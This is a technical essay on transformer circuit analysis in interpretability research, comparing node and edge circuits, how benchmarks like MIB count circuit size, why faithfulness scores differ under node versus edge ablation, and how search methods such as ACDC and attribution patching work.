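The other study looks at fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a particular task. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of mathematical problem. (They are not the group behind the IOI circuit.) On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, for example, the model's accuracy rose from 18% to about 80%. At intervals during training, the researchers gave each edge an attribution score, a gradient-based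 estimate of how much ablating it would change the output, and kept 5% of the edges as the circuit.

They then counted how many nodes and edges entered or left the circuit between consecutive checkpoints, divided each count by the number in the initial circuit, and averaged over the checkpoints. On three tasks, the rate for edges was two to three times the rate for nodes. The edge rate also exceeded the node rate in GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B, and when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of a small added set. They conclude that fine-tuning works mainly by changing connections.

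We would expect edges to change at a higher rate than nodes from noise as well as from rewiring, so this conclusion needs a baseline that the comparison lacks. A node leaves the circuit only when it loses all of its kept edges, so the set of nodes will usually be more stable than the set of edges, even if the edges change at random. Pythia-1.4B, with 24 layers of 16 heads each, has 410 nodes and, with one input per head, 80,581 edges. Keeping 5% of the edges leaves about 4,000, or roughly 20 per node, since each edge connects two nodes. If half of the kept edges dropped out at random, a node with 20 edges would lose all of them about once in a million cases. Real circuits spread their edges less evenly, and nodes with only one or two kept edges enter and leave more easily.

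A better comparison would extract the circuit twice from the same checkpoint, using different prompts, and subtract the differences between the two from the changes during training. Wang, Hu and colleagues checked how much a circuit's edges stayed the same when they altered some of the prompts, but they didn't report this for nodes or use it to correct the rates of change.

They also used the edge changes to guide fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to each layer. They gave larger matrices to the five layers with the most edge changes, and compared this with giving them to five random layers. With the smaller of two settings, choosing layers by edge changes improved accuracy by 0.5 to 10.5 percentage points across five tasks. The edge changes therefore contain useful information about where training matters. But the method adds them up by layer, and the researchers did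 not test choosing layers by node changes, which might have worked equally well.

A third result comes from a single, unchanged model, GPT-2 small, in which Hanna and colleagues compared two ways of scoring edges. Both methods produced circuits that shared most of their nodes with circuits earlier researchers had found by intervention, but on many tasks one method's circuits were more faithful. Because the overlap was incomplete, missing nodes may account for part of the gap. Still, finding most of the right nodes did not guarantee that a circuit would reproduce the model's behaviour.

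### Whether a node circuit explains an algorithm

These examples suggest a general argument:

1. To explain an algorithm, we have to specify which steps use the results of which other steps.
2. A node circuit leaves this open, because it keeps every connection among its nodes.
3. Therefore, a node circuit doesn't by itself explain an algorithm.

The crossed networks support the first premise. One computes a²b and the other ab², and they differ only in their wiring. A node circuit lists the parts a behaviour depends on, which is enough for a less demanding kind of explanation, but the same list fits more than one algorithm. The second premise follows from the definition of a node circuit, although it matters less when a circuit is so small that few wirings are possible.

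An edge circuit is also an incomplete explanation, because it doesn't show what the parts compute. Wang and colleagues needed separate experiments to find out what the S-inhibition heads pass on, using prompts that changed the names and their positions independently. Several sets of edges may also fit the same behaviour equally well.

Once researchers know which heads matter, they can fill in some of the wiring by looking at where each head attends and what its weights do. Wang and colleagues used attention patterns at almost every step, and these sometimes pointed to routes that their circuit lacked. For example, when they tried prompts with a second "Mary", they noticed that the S-inhibition heads also attended to it. This is the route that Nainani and colleagues later had to add.

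An attention pattern shows which position a head reads from, but not which earlier component wrote the information there. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads pass on the position of the first "John" while attending mainly to the second. Wang and colleagues inferred that other heads must have brought this information to the second "John", but they needed path patching to identify them.

Attention patterns also can't distinguish the two kinds of induction, because the induction head attends to the same token whether the guiding information arrives through the keys or the queries. The researchers had to patch each input separately to find out which one mattered.

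Inspecting the weights comes closer to showing how heads are connected, since virtual weights measure how strongly one head can read from another. Elhage and colleagues used weights to work out how induction heads operate in two-layer models without MLPs. However, weights don't show what a head receives on a particular prompt, and information can also pass through MLPs between heads. Even in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues left out the full weight analysis of their induction heads for lack of time.

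A node circuit can be a good start on an explanation, especially since it reduces the number of connections left to check. But it doesn't specify the wiring, which has to come from another source. When researchers can't determine the wiring from attention patterns and weights, they still have to intervene on the connections themselves.

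## How large each kind of circuit is

Researchers usually want the smallest circuit that still reproduces a behaviour, because they have to explain every part they keep. The size of a node circuit is measured in nodes and the size of an edge circuit in edges, and neither number determines the other. For example, Conmy and colleagues' search algorithm, ACDC, returned 68 edges of GPT-2 small for the Greater-Than task, in which the model continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. That many edges could connect as few as 8 of the model's 158 nodes or more than 60. A circuit with 168 edges, about 0.5% of the total, can include every component. One such circuit consists of 12 separate chains from the input to the output, each passing through one head per layer, with the 12 MLP layers inserted into one of the chains.

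### Converting nodes into edges

MIB, the benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, ranks node circuits and edge circuits on one scale, so it needs a common unit of size. It treats keeping a node as equivalent to keeping all of the node's outgoing edges. It also accepts circuits that keep only some of a component's neurons, where a neuron means one dimension of a vector such as the component's output. The resulting size is the weighted edge count,

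|C| = sum over edges u→v in C of |N(u) ∩ N(C)| / |N(u)|,

where N(u) is the set of neurons in component u and N(C) is the set of neurons in the circuit. A component kept whole adds 1 for each of its outgoing edges, and a component with an eighth of its neurons adds an eighth for each. An edge circuit made of whole components simply pays for the edges it lists. Dividing by the number of edges in the full model turns the count into a percentage. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, used the same count for a competition built on the benchmark.

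The other option is to measure a node circuit's size by counting only its induced edges, those with both ends in the circuit. These edges alone reproduce the circuit's logits, as proved earlier, but MIB's rule also counts the outgoing edges to ablated nodes.

The two counts differ by a larger factor in smaller circuits. Suppose a circuit keeps a fraction p of the nodes, spread evenly through the model. Its outgoing edges are then roughly a fraction p of all edges, but its induced edges are only about p², because both ends have to be in the circuit. A circuit with 10% of the nodes therefore has about 10% of the edges if we count outgoing edges, and about 1% if we count induced edges.

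MIB's rule has practical advantages. Each node adds a fixed amount to the circuit's size, while the number of induced edges it adds depends on which other nodes are already in the circuit. The rule also extends easily to parts of components. But the induced count better describes how much of the network the circuit uses.

### Converting edges into nodes

Researchers usually count a node as part of an edge circuit if it keeps at least one edge. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) used this rule in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* to compare their edge circuits with circuits earlier researchers had found by hand, because that work had identified components but not the edges between them.

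Edge circuits tend to look large when measured by node count, because a head with one kept edge in and one out counts as much as a head with hundreds. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports edge circuits for six tasks, and these circuits contain between 51% and 77% of the nodes. The search was designed to find circuits with few edges, but not explicitly to reduce the number of nodes.

### The IOI circuit under each count

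The 26-head IOI circuit is a node circuit, so we can convert it into edges both ways. We calculated the following figures from the 32,491-edge graph of GPT-2 small; they are not published results.

A head in layer *l* sends its output to three inputs of each of the 12 heads in every later layer, to the MLP layers from its own layer onwards, and to the final output. That makes

36(11 − *l*) + (12 − *l*) + 1 = 409 − 37*l*

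outgoing edges, or 409 for a head in layer 0 and 2 for a head in layer 11. An MLP layer has one fewer than a head in the same layer, and the input embedding has 445. The layer numbers of the 26 heads add up to 189, so the heads have 26 × 409 − 37 × 189 = 3,641 outgoing edges. With the input, the total is 4,086.

There are 990 induced edges. Of these, 885 run between heads, three for each of the 295 pairs of heads in different layers. Another 78 run from the input to the heads, 26 from the heads to the output, and one from the input directly to the output.

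| Nodes kept | Outgoing edges | Induced edges |
|---|---|---|
| 26 heads, input and output | 4,086 (12.6%) | 990 (3.0%) |
| The same with all 12 MLP layers | 6,540 (20.1%) | 1,770 (5.4%) |

The second row describes the circuit that the original researchers tested, since they kept every MLP layer running. One could therefore report the IOI circuit as 3% or 20% of the model's edges without an arithmetic error. In the first row, 3,096 of the 4,086 outgoing edges (about three quarters) lead to ablated components.

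This matters for benchmark results because MIB measures faithfulness at a series of fixed sizes, starting at 0.1% of the edges, which is 32 edges in this graph. A single head in layer 10 counts as 39 edges, so a node circuit of that size can contain whole components only from the last layer. At 1%, or 324 edges, it still cannot contain a whole head from any of the first three layers. An edge circuit of either size can include heads from any layer if it keeps only a few of their edges.

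Mueller and colleagues suggest that this extra size is probably why node circuits do poorly on their benchmark, MIB, since they "simply cannot be as sparse as edge circuits". The difference in size is partly due to MIB's counting rule. Writing out the IOI node circuit as a list of 990 edges would leave the logits unchanged on every prompt but reduce its measured size from 12.6% to 3.0%. Node circuits are at a disadvantage because they have to keep all the edges among their nodes, but MIB's rule makes that disadvantage look larger than it is.

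### Percentages and absolute numbers

Percentages differ less than raw counts between counting conventions. If each head has one input instead of three, the 26 heads, together with the input and output, have 348 induced edges instead of 990, but this is still 3.0% of the smaller graph. The share of outgoing edges changes from 12.6% to 12.7%.

However, percentages can be misleading in comparisons between models. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC to extract circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models. On average, their circuits kept 4.4% of the edges in Pythia-410m and 9.1% in Pythia-1b. But Pythia-1b has fewer layers and heads despite having more parameters, so its graph has only 10,009 edges, compared with 80,581 for Pythia-410m. Its circuits therefore contain about 900 edges, and those of Pythia-410m about 3,500.

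A circuit with a tiny share of a model's edges can still be too large to interpret fully. Bhaskar and colleagues found a circuit in CodeLlama-13B for evaluating expressions such as "(True and False) or True". It has 1,041 edges, about 0.03% of the model's 3.9 million, but they could interpret only a small part of it. Circuits made of whole nodes can be much larger under MIB's rule, which counts a node as all of its outgoing edges. CodeLlama-13B has 40 layers of 40 heads, so one head in the first layer counts as 4,721 edges, more than four times as many as the entire circuit.

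### Learned node circuits and edge circuits

*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* compares the two kinds of circuit directly. The researchers searched GPT-2 small for node circuits on IOI, Greater-Than, and gendered pronouns, a task in which the model should continue "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". To compare sizes, they expressed the sizes of node circuits in edges and the sizes of edge circuits in nodes.

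Their method gives each node a mask m between 0 and 1 and sets its output to

m × (output on the original prompt) + (1 − m) × (output on the corrupted prompt).

A mask of 1 keeps the node and a mask of 0 ablates it. Gradient descent adjusts the masks, leaving the model's own weights alone, to reduce a loss with three parts:

1. The difference between the circuit's predictions and the full model's.
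2. A penalty if the correct answer does not beat the wrong one by a chosen margin.
3. A penalty on the expected number of nodes that remain.

After training, the researchers round every mask to 0 or 1. They use separate masks for whole attention layers, MLP layers, individual heads and the neurons inside them. Switching off a larger unit also switches off everything in it.

The researchers compared the results with two edge methods. Edge attribution patching ranks edges by their attribution scores and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Edge Pruning, from Bhaskar and colleagues, also learns masks by gradient descent, but mainly on edges. The researchers also included DiscoGP, but they note that its use of zero ablation limits the comparison.

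The KL divergence in the last column measures how far the circuit's probabilities for the next token are from the full model's. It is 0 if they are identical.

| Task | Method | Heads removed | MLP layers removed | Edges removed | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Edge attribution patching | 19.4% | 0% | 96.7% | 2.447 |
| | Edge Pruning | 43.1% | 0% | 94.8% | 0.169 |
| | Node masks | 76.4% | 50.0% | 93.7% | 0.466 |
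| Gendered pronouns | Edge attribution patching | 26.4% | 0% | 93.7% | 0.148 |
| | Edge Pruning | 72.2% | 0% | 98.9% | 0.070 |
| | Node masks | 77.8% | 75.0% | 94.7% | 0.337 |
| Greater-Than | Edge attribution patching | 21.5% | 0% | 96.0% | 0.086 |
| | Edge Pruning | 75.0% | 0% | 98.8% | 0.044 |
| | Node masks | 93.8% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 0.048 |

The node circuits contain the fewest heads and MLP layers on every task. On IOI and gendered pronouns, though, they have more edges than the Edge Pruning circuits, with almost five times as many on pronouns. On Greater-Than, the node circuit has 9 heads and 6 MLP layers, and it also has fewer edges than the Edge Pruning circuit.

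Edge Pruning's circuits have a lower KL divergence than the node circuits on all three tasks, although the difference on Greater-Than is very small. The node circuits are closer to the model than the circuits from edge attribution patching on IOI and Greater-Than, but not on pronouns. The size of the IOI circuit from edge attribution patching means little because that circuit did not give the right answer on any test prompt.

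The paper has conflicting head counts for Edge Pruning on Greater-Than. Its summary gives the reduction as 75%, but its layer-by-layer list includes 74 of the 144 heads, which would mean that Edge Pruning removed only 49%. The node circuit has far fewer heads in either case.

### How fair the comparison is

The researchers convert their node circuits into edge counts by assuming that all remaining nodes are fully connected, which gives the induced count. They call this a conservative estimate, and it is conservative about how many edges the task needs, since some of the induced edges may be unnecessary. But the node circuit they tested keeps all of those edges.

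MIB's rule, which counts all the outgoing edges of the kept components, would have given much larger node circuits. Using the paper's lists of kept components and the 32,491-edge graph, the IOI circuit has 28.4% of all edges by this rule, compared with 6.0% if only induced edges are counted. The Greater-Than circuit has 10.8% by MIB's rule, or about 7% if each component's edges are scaled by the share of its neurons that it keeps, as MIB's formula allows. Edge Pruning kept about 1.2% of edges on Greater-Than, so the node circuit is several times larger than Edge Pruning's by MIB's rule but smaller when only induced edges are counted.

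Converting edge circuits into nodes is harsher, because a node counts as removed only if the search has removed all of its edges. Edge Pruning's IOI circuit keeps 82 heads and all 12 MLP layers. A node circuit with the same components would have 11,450 induced edges, or 35% of the graph. Edge Pruning keeps about 1,700 edges, so it has removed around 85% of the possible connections among its own nodes, which the node count doesn't reflect.

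As an exception that favours the edge methods, the researchers counted an attention head as kept only if it still had an intact value input. Some heads counted as removed may still have an effect, because a head with ablated values and intact queries or keys can change its attention weights in response to the original prompt.

The edge methods also did less to favor circuits with few nodes. Edge attribution patching ranks each edge separately, with no preference for removing all of a node's edges. For Edge Pruning, Bhaskar and colleagues found that they had trouble reaching very small circuits with edge masks alone, so they added a mask for each node that could remove all its outgoing edges at once. They write in the main text that the size penalty applies only to the edge masks, but their appendix lists target node sparsities of 0.68 to 0.72 for the GPT-2 experiments, which suggests that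 there was some pressure to drop nodes too. They held these targets largely fixed while they varied the target for edges, so they still weren't looking for the fewest possible nodes.

Ideally, we would compare a node search with an edge search that penalises both nodes and edges. Without that comparison, we can't tell how many of the 82 heads in Edge Pruning's IOI circuit are needed for the task and how many remain because the search barely penalised keeping them.

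The KL divergences aren't a fair comparison of nodes with edges either. The node method also removed neurons inside the components it kept, including about 20% of the output neurons in the six MLP layers of its IOI circuit, while the edge methods kept or removed connections between whole components. A node circuit with the same heads and MLP layers but all their neurons might have matched the model better. The two losses also differ. The node method's loss rewards both correct answers and agreement with the model, while Edge Pruning's rewards only agreement. This may be why the node circuit for IOI has about the same accuracy as Edge Pruning's and a larger logit difference (5.01 compared with 3.62), but a worse KL divergence.

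Finally, the comparison uses one circuit per method and task, although each search can produce larger or smaller circuits depending on its settings. Comparing sizes at equal faithfulness is more informative. Bhaskar and colleagues did this for two edge methods on IOI and found that Edge Pruning with 98.8% of edges removed was about as faithful as ACDC with 96.8% removed. In another of their experiments, Edge Pruning removed 96.6% of edges and had a KL divergence of 0.25. The node circuit for IOI kept nearly twice as many edges and had a KL divergence of 0.466. The two papers used test sets of different sizes, but both used 30 sentence templates and 200 training examples, so Edge Pruning's advantage on this task is probably larger than the table shows.

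The node circuit and Edge Pruning's circuit are about equally faithful only on Greater-Than, where the node circuit has fewer heads, MLP layers and induced edges. Every node circuit is also an edge circuit, so node circuits can't be inherently smaller. Leaving aside the neurons that the node method removed, Edge Pruning could have returned the node circuit's roughly 260 edges, but its search didn't find them.

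## Why one circuit scores differently under node and edge ablation

A single circuit can get different scores depending on whether the researcher ablates the nodes or the edges outside it. Two search methods can also get different scores because they return different circuits, so we hold the circuit fixed here and change only the type of ablation.

### The effect of the omitted edges

In the earlier network where source u raises the output through v and lowers it through w, the full model outputs 4 and the corrupted run outputs 0. The edge circuit that omits only u→w outputs 5, so its faithfulness under edge ablation is 5/4, or 125%. This circuit still uses every node, so node ablation leaves the full model intact. The edge u→w carries its true value again, and the score is 4/4, or 100%.

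If we also omit t→w, w receives only ablated values. The output is 3 and the score falls to 75%, while a test that keeps all four nodes still gives 100%. This example is a little artificial, because t has no kept edges left and many researchers would drop it from the list of nodes. The earlier network with components A and B avoids this problem. Omitting A→O there lowers the output from 12 to 10 and the score to 83%. A stays in the circuit because of its edge to B, so the node test restores A→O and gives 100%.

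As proved earlier, a node circuit behaves exactly like its induced edges. Scoring an edge circuit by node ablation therefore amounts to scoring a larger edge circuit that also contains every omitted edge between two kept nodes. The two scores differ by the joint effect of those extra edges. Edge ablation gives the higher score if they hinder the correct answer on balance, and the lower score if they help.

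A real circuit can have many such edges. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have 885 connections among them, and the explanation of the circuit relies on only some of them.

### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as heads joined by particular connections at particular token positions, but their figure of 87% came from a test that ablated nodes. Miller and colleagues retested the circuit, varying whether they ablated nodes or edges, whether the replacement values were means or came from single corrupted prompts, and whether the test distinguished between token positions.

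Edge ablation gave substantially higher scores than node ablation. When the test used the specified token positions, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that on a typical prompt the isolated circuit preferred the correct name by a wider margin than GPT-2 small did. Miller and colleagues find this concerning because this version of the test is the closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed. They add that Wang and colleagues would have had much less confidence in the circuit if they had seen scores this far from 100%, and might have included different edges.

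The omitted connections among the 26 heads therefore hinder the correct answer on balance. The experiment ablates them all together, so it doesn't show which ones are responsible. Some may feed the negative name movers, which would then stay in the circuit but have less effect than usual. Because Wang and colleagues didn't treat MLP layers as nodes, the result could also depend on which MLP connections the edge test includes.

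The other choices also affected the scores:

- Values from single corrupted prompts gave lower scores than means. The difference was statistically significant for node ablation but not for edge ablation.
- Scores were consistently lower when the test didn't distinguish between token positions.
- Prompts that mention the two names in the order "Mary", "John", "John" scored lower than prompts that begin with "John", "Mary", "John".
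- Scores rose steadily with the number of three-name prompts used to calculate the means.

Miller and colleagues measured the last two effects with node ablation only. The last effect is a reason not to compare their edge scores directly with the published 87%, because Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven prompts per sentence template, while Miller and colleagues used a set of 100 prompts when they compared nodes with edges. It is fairer to compare Miller and colleagues' edge scores with their own node scores, and the edge scores were higher in that comparison too.

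### Averages and individual prompts

The 87% also depends on whether averaging or division comes first. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Miller and colleagues also tried calculating a percentage for each prompt and averaging the percentages, which gave substantially higher scores.

Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Prompts on which the model gives the two names nearly equal logits have a particularly strong effect on this second average, because their percentages come from dividing by a number close to zero. If the model's difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, that prompt scores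 20,000%. Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

Such outliers barely affect a median, so they don't explain the high median edge score. But the scores varied a lot even without them. With node ablation, the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the prompts, was as wide as 50%. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while being too weak on many prompts and too strong on many others. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should have low variance across prompts as well as a good average, and encourage researchers to report the worst case too.

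### The docstring circuit

Edge ablation doesn't always raise the score. Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit that Heimersheim and Janiak had found in a transformer with four layers of attention heads and no MLPs. The model reads a Python function whose documentation describes the arguments one by one, and must predict the name of the next argument. The score is the percentage of prompts on which the correct name has the highest logit.

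Heimersheim and Janiak also specified edges and token positions but tested only nodes, without distinguishing positions. They took their replacement values from corrupted prompts, in which the function's arguments have different names. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the circuit scored lower than in the original test with these same values and higher with mean values.

Testing at the specified token positions also lowered the scores substantially. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit relies on significant computation at positions outside its specification. In the IOI result, by contrast, distinguishing positions raised the scores. A finer division into edges or positions has an unpredictable effect on the score because it removes some influences that help and some that hinder.

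A third circuit, from work by Nanda and colleagues, suggests why the replacement values matter so much. Pythia-2.8B has to recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Ablating the whole model with means left it at about 33% accuracy, which is what guessing among three sports would give. Ablating it with values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport left it at 0%, and the edge circuit also scored 0% with these values. Miller and colleagues explain that the corrupted prompt does more than remove the right answer, since it also adds evidence for a wrong one. Something similar may have happened with the docstring circuit, whose corrupted prompts contain a specific set of wrong names. (Nanda and colleagues were trying to locate where the model recalls facts, not to find a complete circuit, so the 0% doesn't refute their claim.)

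However, ablating with means sometimes lowers a circuit's score more than ablating with values from corrupted prompts. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models further so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges, used values from corrupted prompts for all its main results. When the researchers switched to means, the accuracy of docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B fell to zero, although one in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 92%. They suggest that circuits become more sensitive to the choice of values as the test ablates more edges. If so, edge tests should be more sensitive than node tests, because they ablate every connection that node tests do, plus others. Miller and colleagues' docstring results fit this, but their IOI results don't clearly support it, because the choice of values had a significant effect only in the node test.

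*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that good scores were much easier to get with activation patching than with mean ablation, but that the resulting circuits were less complete and "qualitatively unsatisfying". This is compatible with Miller and colleagues' results, despite the apparent contradiction, because Miller and colleagues tested existing circuits, while the 2025 paper describes searches for new circuits under each kind of ablation. A search that uses activation patching can leave out anything that is the same in the original and corrupted prompts, so an incomplete circuit can more easily get a high score.

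### Scores above 100%

A faithfulness score of 125% means that the circuit's margin in favour of the correct answer is 25% larger than the full model's, after subtracting the empty circuit's margin from both. This happens when the circuit omits a part of the model that reduced the margin, or when the replacement values push the output towards the correct answer, so the score should not be read as the percentage of the behaviour that the circuit explains.

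*Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives the first of these reasons for scores above 100% in its own neuron circuits. The effect was small on average, with circuits of 20 neurons for 16 different prompts scoring a mean of 101%.

Whether a high score is good depends on the purpose of the circuit. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers have used faithfulness both to find the parts that make a model perform well and to find all the parts that affect the behaviour, including harmful ones. MIB has a separate measure for each purpose. Both start from a curve of faithfulness f against circuit size k, the proportion of edges kept:

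CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher values are better, and scores above 100% raise it. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 100%, so its best value is zero. At a given size, circuits with scores of 75% and 125% add the same amount to CMD, but the second adds more to CPR. Arad and colleagues recommend CMD for explaining the full algorithm behind a behaviour.

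Wang and colleagues wanted the IOI circuit to explain what GPT-2 small does. For that purpose, a median score well over 100% is a failure, even though the circuit performs the task very well, because a score of 150% is as far from the model's behaviour as a score of 50%.

CMD also has a weakness, which *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes. To build circuits for this measure, researchers rank components by the size of their effect and ignore its sign. A search that correctly identifies strong harmful components will add them early, which lowers the faithfulness of its small circuits. In the network with u, t, v and w, adding edges that the full model uses can likewise lower faithfulness until other edges are added. The edges u→v and v→y alone score 75%. Adding u→w and w→y lowers the score to 50%, and it reaches 100% only when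 we add t→w.

Researchers can also raise scores by choosing which edges to leave out. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) give priority to edges with strong positive attribution scores, which they describe as a way to balance performance against faithfulness. This makes sense for CPR, but an explanation of the whole behaviour should also include edges that hinder the correct answer, since they are as much a part of the mechanism as edges that help.

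Some researchers now openly report scores above 100%. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), a study of refusal and sycophancy in language models, calls them "overshoot" and does not cap them. But it counts any circuit that scores at least 85% as faithful, so a circuit at 150% passes even though it is further from 100% than a circuit at 80%, which fails. If the aim is to match the model, the criterion should also have an upper limit.

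Another option is KL divergence, which counts an overshoot as an error. Bhaskar and colleagues use it with edge ablation to evaluate their edge circuits, but warn that even a circuit that matches the model's outputs perfectly can misrepresent how the model computes them. A logit-difference score of exactly 100% is even weaker evidence, because a circuit can reach it by omitting helpful and harmful edges whose effects cancel out.

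### Whether the test should match the specification

Miller and colleagues conclude from their experiments that researchers who specify a circuit as a set of edges should test it by ablating edges, and that if they also specify token positions, the test should use those positions. They don't think there is always a correct choice for other parts of the method, such as the replacement values. No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed used the same combination of choices.

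Researchers should test an edge circuit with edge ablation, because a node test restores the connections the circuit omits, and these may be responsible for a good or poor score. They can use either test on a node circuit, because the two are then equivalent.

A node test of an edge circuit is still a valid test of the weaker claim that the listed components are sufficient with all their connections intact, so the 87% remains evidence about the 26 heads. If a circuit does well in the node test and badly in the edge test, the problem lies in the connections among the listed nodes, and the researcher doesn't have to look for new nodes. For IOI, the omitted connections matter, but it takes both tests to show this.

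Wang and colleagues may have meant their edges to describe the most important connections, not all of them. If so, an edge test is too strict, because it ablates connections that they never claimed were irrelevant. The tested claim is then only about the heads, and the wiring is an additional hypothesis that rests on the path patching experiments. Researchers can reasonably make this weaker claim if they state it explicitly.

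One objection to edge ablation is that it gives components unusual combinations of inputs. The model produces each replacement value when it runs on a corrupted prompt, but it may never produce that value together with the original values on the other edges. A strange result could therefore come from the unfamiliar combination rather than the missing information. Node ablation has the same problem, though edge ablation mixes original and replacement values more finely. Edge scores therefore need careful interpretation, but node ablation still doesn't test edges.

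Later work has mostly accepted the rule, though not everyone follows it. The strongest support comes from Bayat Makou and colleagues, who recommend edge ablation as the main test. They found circuits for the copying task in Pythia models using five sets of prompts that differed in how common the words were. For each model, they then tested the edges shared by the circuits for all five sets. Accuracy was between 12% and 62%, depending on the model, when they kept only the shared edges, and between 51% and 99% under source-level evaluation, which is equivalent to a node test. The gap ranged from 22 percentage points in the smallest model to 85 in Pythia-1.4b.

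These figures are an extreme case because the shared edges are only part of each circuit. The complete circuits did much better under edge ablation, recovering at least 80% of the model's accuracy in all but the smallest Pythia model. Still, the result shows that node ablation can be very misleading, since in Pythia-1.4b a set of edges that could hardly do the task scored almost perfectly under it.

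Bayat Makou and colleagues also recommend treating the node-style score as an upper bound on the edge score. This fits their data but isn't true in general, since the IOI circuit scored higher under edge ablation. The two studies probably differ because of what the tested circuits leave out. The shared edges lack many connections that ACDC had identified as useful for some of the prompts, so restoring connections mostly helps. Accuracy also hides overshoot, because a circuit that gives the correct word too large a margin still counts as correct, whereas it would score above 100% on logit difference.

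*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) follows the part of the rule about token positions. It cites Miller and colleagues on the difference between node and edge patching, and restores activations only at the positions that each edge specifies. By contrast, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses its node-ablation formula for every circuit, "including for edge-based ablations". This departs from the rule, but the paper doesn't argue that node tests are adequate for edge circuits.

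## Searching over nodes and searching over edges

Researchers have to find a circuit before they can test it, and GPT-2 small has far too many possible circuits to try them all. Most automated searches ablate items one at a time, estimate the effects of ablation from gradients, or train a mask for each item. Each method can work on nodes or on edges. This choice affects what a search can miss, and it changes the compute required much more for some searches than for others.

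### Ablating one item at a time

The simplest search ablates one node or edge, records how much the output changes, restores it and moves on to the next. Scoring every head and MLP layer in GPT-2 small this way takes 156 forward passes (runs of the model from input to output), while scoring every edge takes 32,491. The gap widens in larger models. CodeLlama-13B has 1,640 heads and MLP layers but almost 3.9 million edges.

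ACDC, the algorithm from Conmy and colleagues, also ablates edges one at a time, but it doesn't restore all of them:

1. Run the corrupted prompts and store every node's output.
2. Start with the full network and work backwards from the output to the input.
3. At each node, ablate each incoming edge in turn. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, leave the edge ablated for the rest of the search. Otherwise, restore it.

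A small network shows why it matters to leave removed edges ablated while testing the rest. A source node u equals 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Two later nodes, c and d, each copy u, and the output is y = c + d − cd, which is 1 if either copy is 1. Ablating only u→c leaves y at 1 because d is still 1, and likewise for u→d. A search that restores each edge before testing the next would therefore discard both edges and lose the behaviour. ACDC leaves the first edge it tests ablated, so y then depends on the other, and ACDC keeps whichever edge it tests second.

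The same procedure works on nodes, and Miller and colleagues built a version of ACDC that ablates nodes instead of edges. Searching over nodes this way is much faster. Bhaskar and colleagues needed over five hours on one H100 processor to run the edge version on GPT-2 small with only 200 examples.

### Attribution scores

Attribution patching estimates the effect of each patch instead of measuring it in a separate run. It uses the gradient of the logit difference, which measures how fast the logit difference changes when we slightly change the numbers at some point in the network. One backward pass, from the output back to the input, gives this gradient at every node's input and output.

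Write Δz(u) = z(u) − z′(u) for the difference between a node's original and ablated output. The two scores are

score of node u = Δz(u) · (gradient at the output of u)

score of edge u→v = Δz(u) · (gradient at the input of v)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A score of 0.5 predicts that ablating the item would lower the logit difference by 0.5, and a negative score predicts that it would raise it.

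Hanna and colleagues explain that scoring every edge takes two forward passes, one on each prompt, and one backward pass. Scoring every node takes the same passes. Scoring edges only requires more multiplications afterwards, so a node search saves little computation here.

The estimate is exact only if the logit difference changes linearly as the activation moves to its ablated value. In the network with y = c + d − cd, the gradient at the input of c is 1 − d. This is 0 on the original prompt, so u and both of its edges score 0, even though ablating u lowers y from 1 to 0.

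Hanna and colleagues reduce this problem with integrated gradients, an older technique for measuring how much each input matters. They blend the embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, calculate the gradient for each blend and use the average in the edge formula. Five blends were enough in their tests, so the search takes about five times as long as plain attribution patching. Blending also lets researchers use KL divergence from the full model as the measure. Plain attribution patching can't use it because the divergence is at its minimum on the original prompt, so its gradient there is zero.

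Another variant blends the activations inside the network instead of the embeddings. Mueller and colleagues give its compute requirement as the number of blends times the number of layers, which is 60 for GPT-2 small with five blends.

### Why a node's score can hide its edges

The node and edge scores have an exact relationship, which follows from the graph:

1. A node u affects the logit difference only through the later nodes that read its output, including the final output node.
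2. Each reader's input is a sum that contains z(u) once, so a small change in z(u) changes every reader's input by the same amount.
3. By the chain rule of calculus, the gradient at the output of u is therefore the sum of the gradients at its readers' inputs. If a change passes through one reader to a later one, the gradient at the first reader's input already includes that effect, so nothing is counted twice.
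4. Multiplying both sides by Δz(u) gives

score of node u = sum of the scores of all edges leaving u.

This also holds with integrated gradients if both scores use the same blended runs.

Positive and negative edge scores can therefore cancel in a node's score. The earlier network had y = v + w, v = 3u and w = 2t − u. If w is changed to 2t − 3u, and the sources u and t are both 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, the edge u→v scores +3, the edge u→w scores −3, and node u scores 0. A search that ranks nodes by the size of their scores would drop u first, while one that ranks edges the same way would put both of u's edges near the top.

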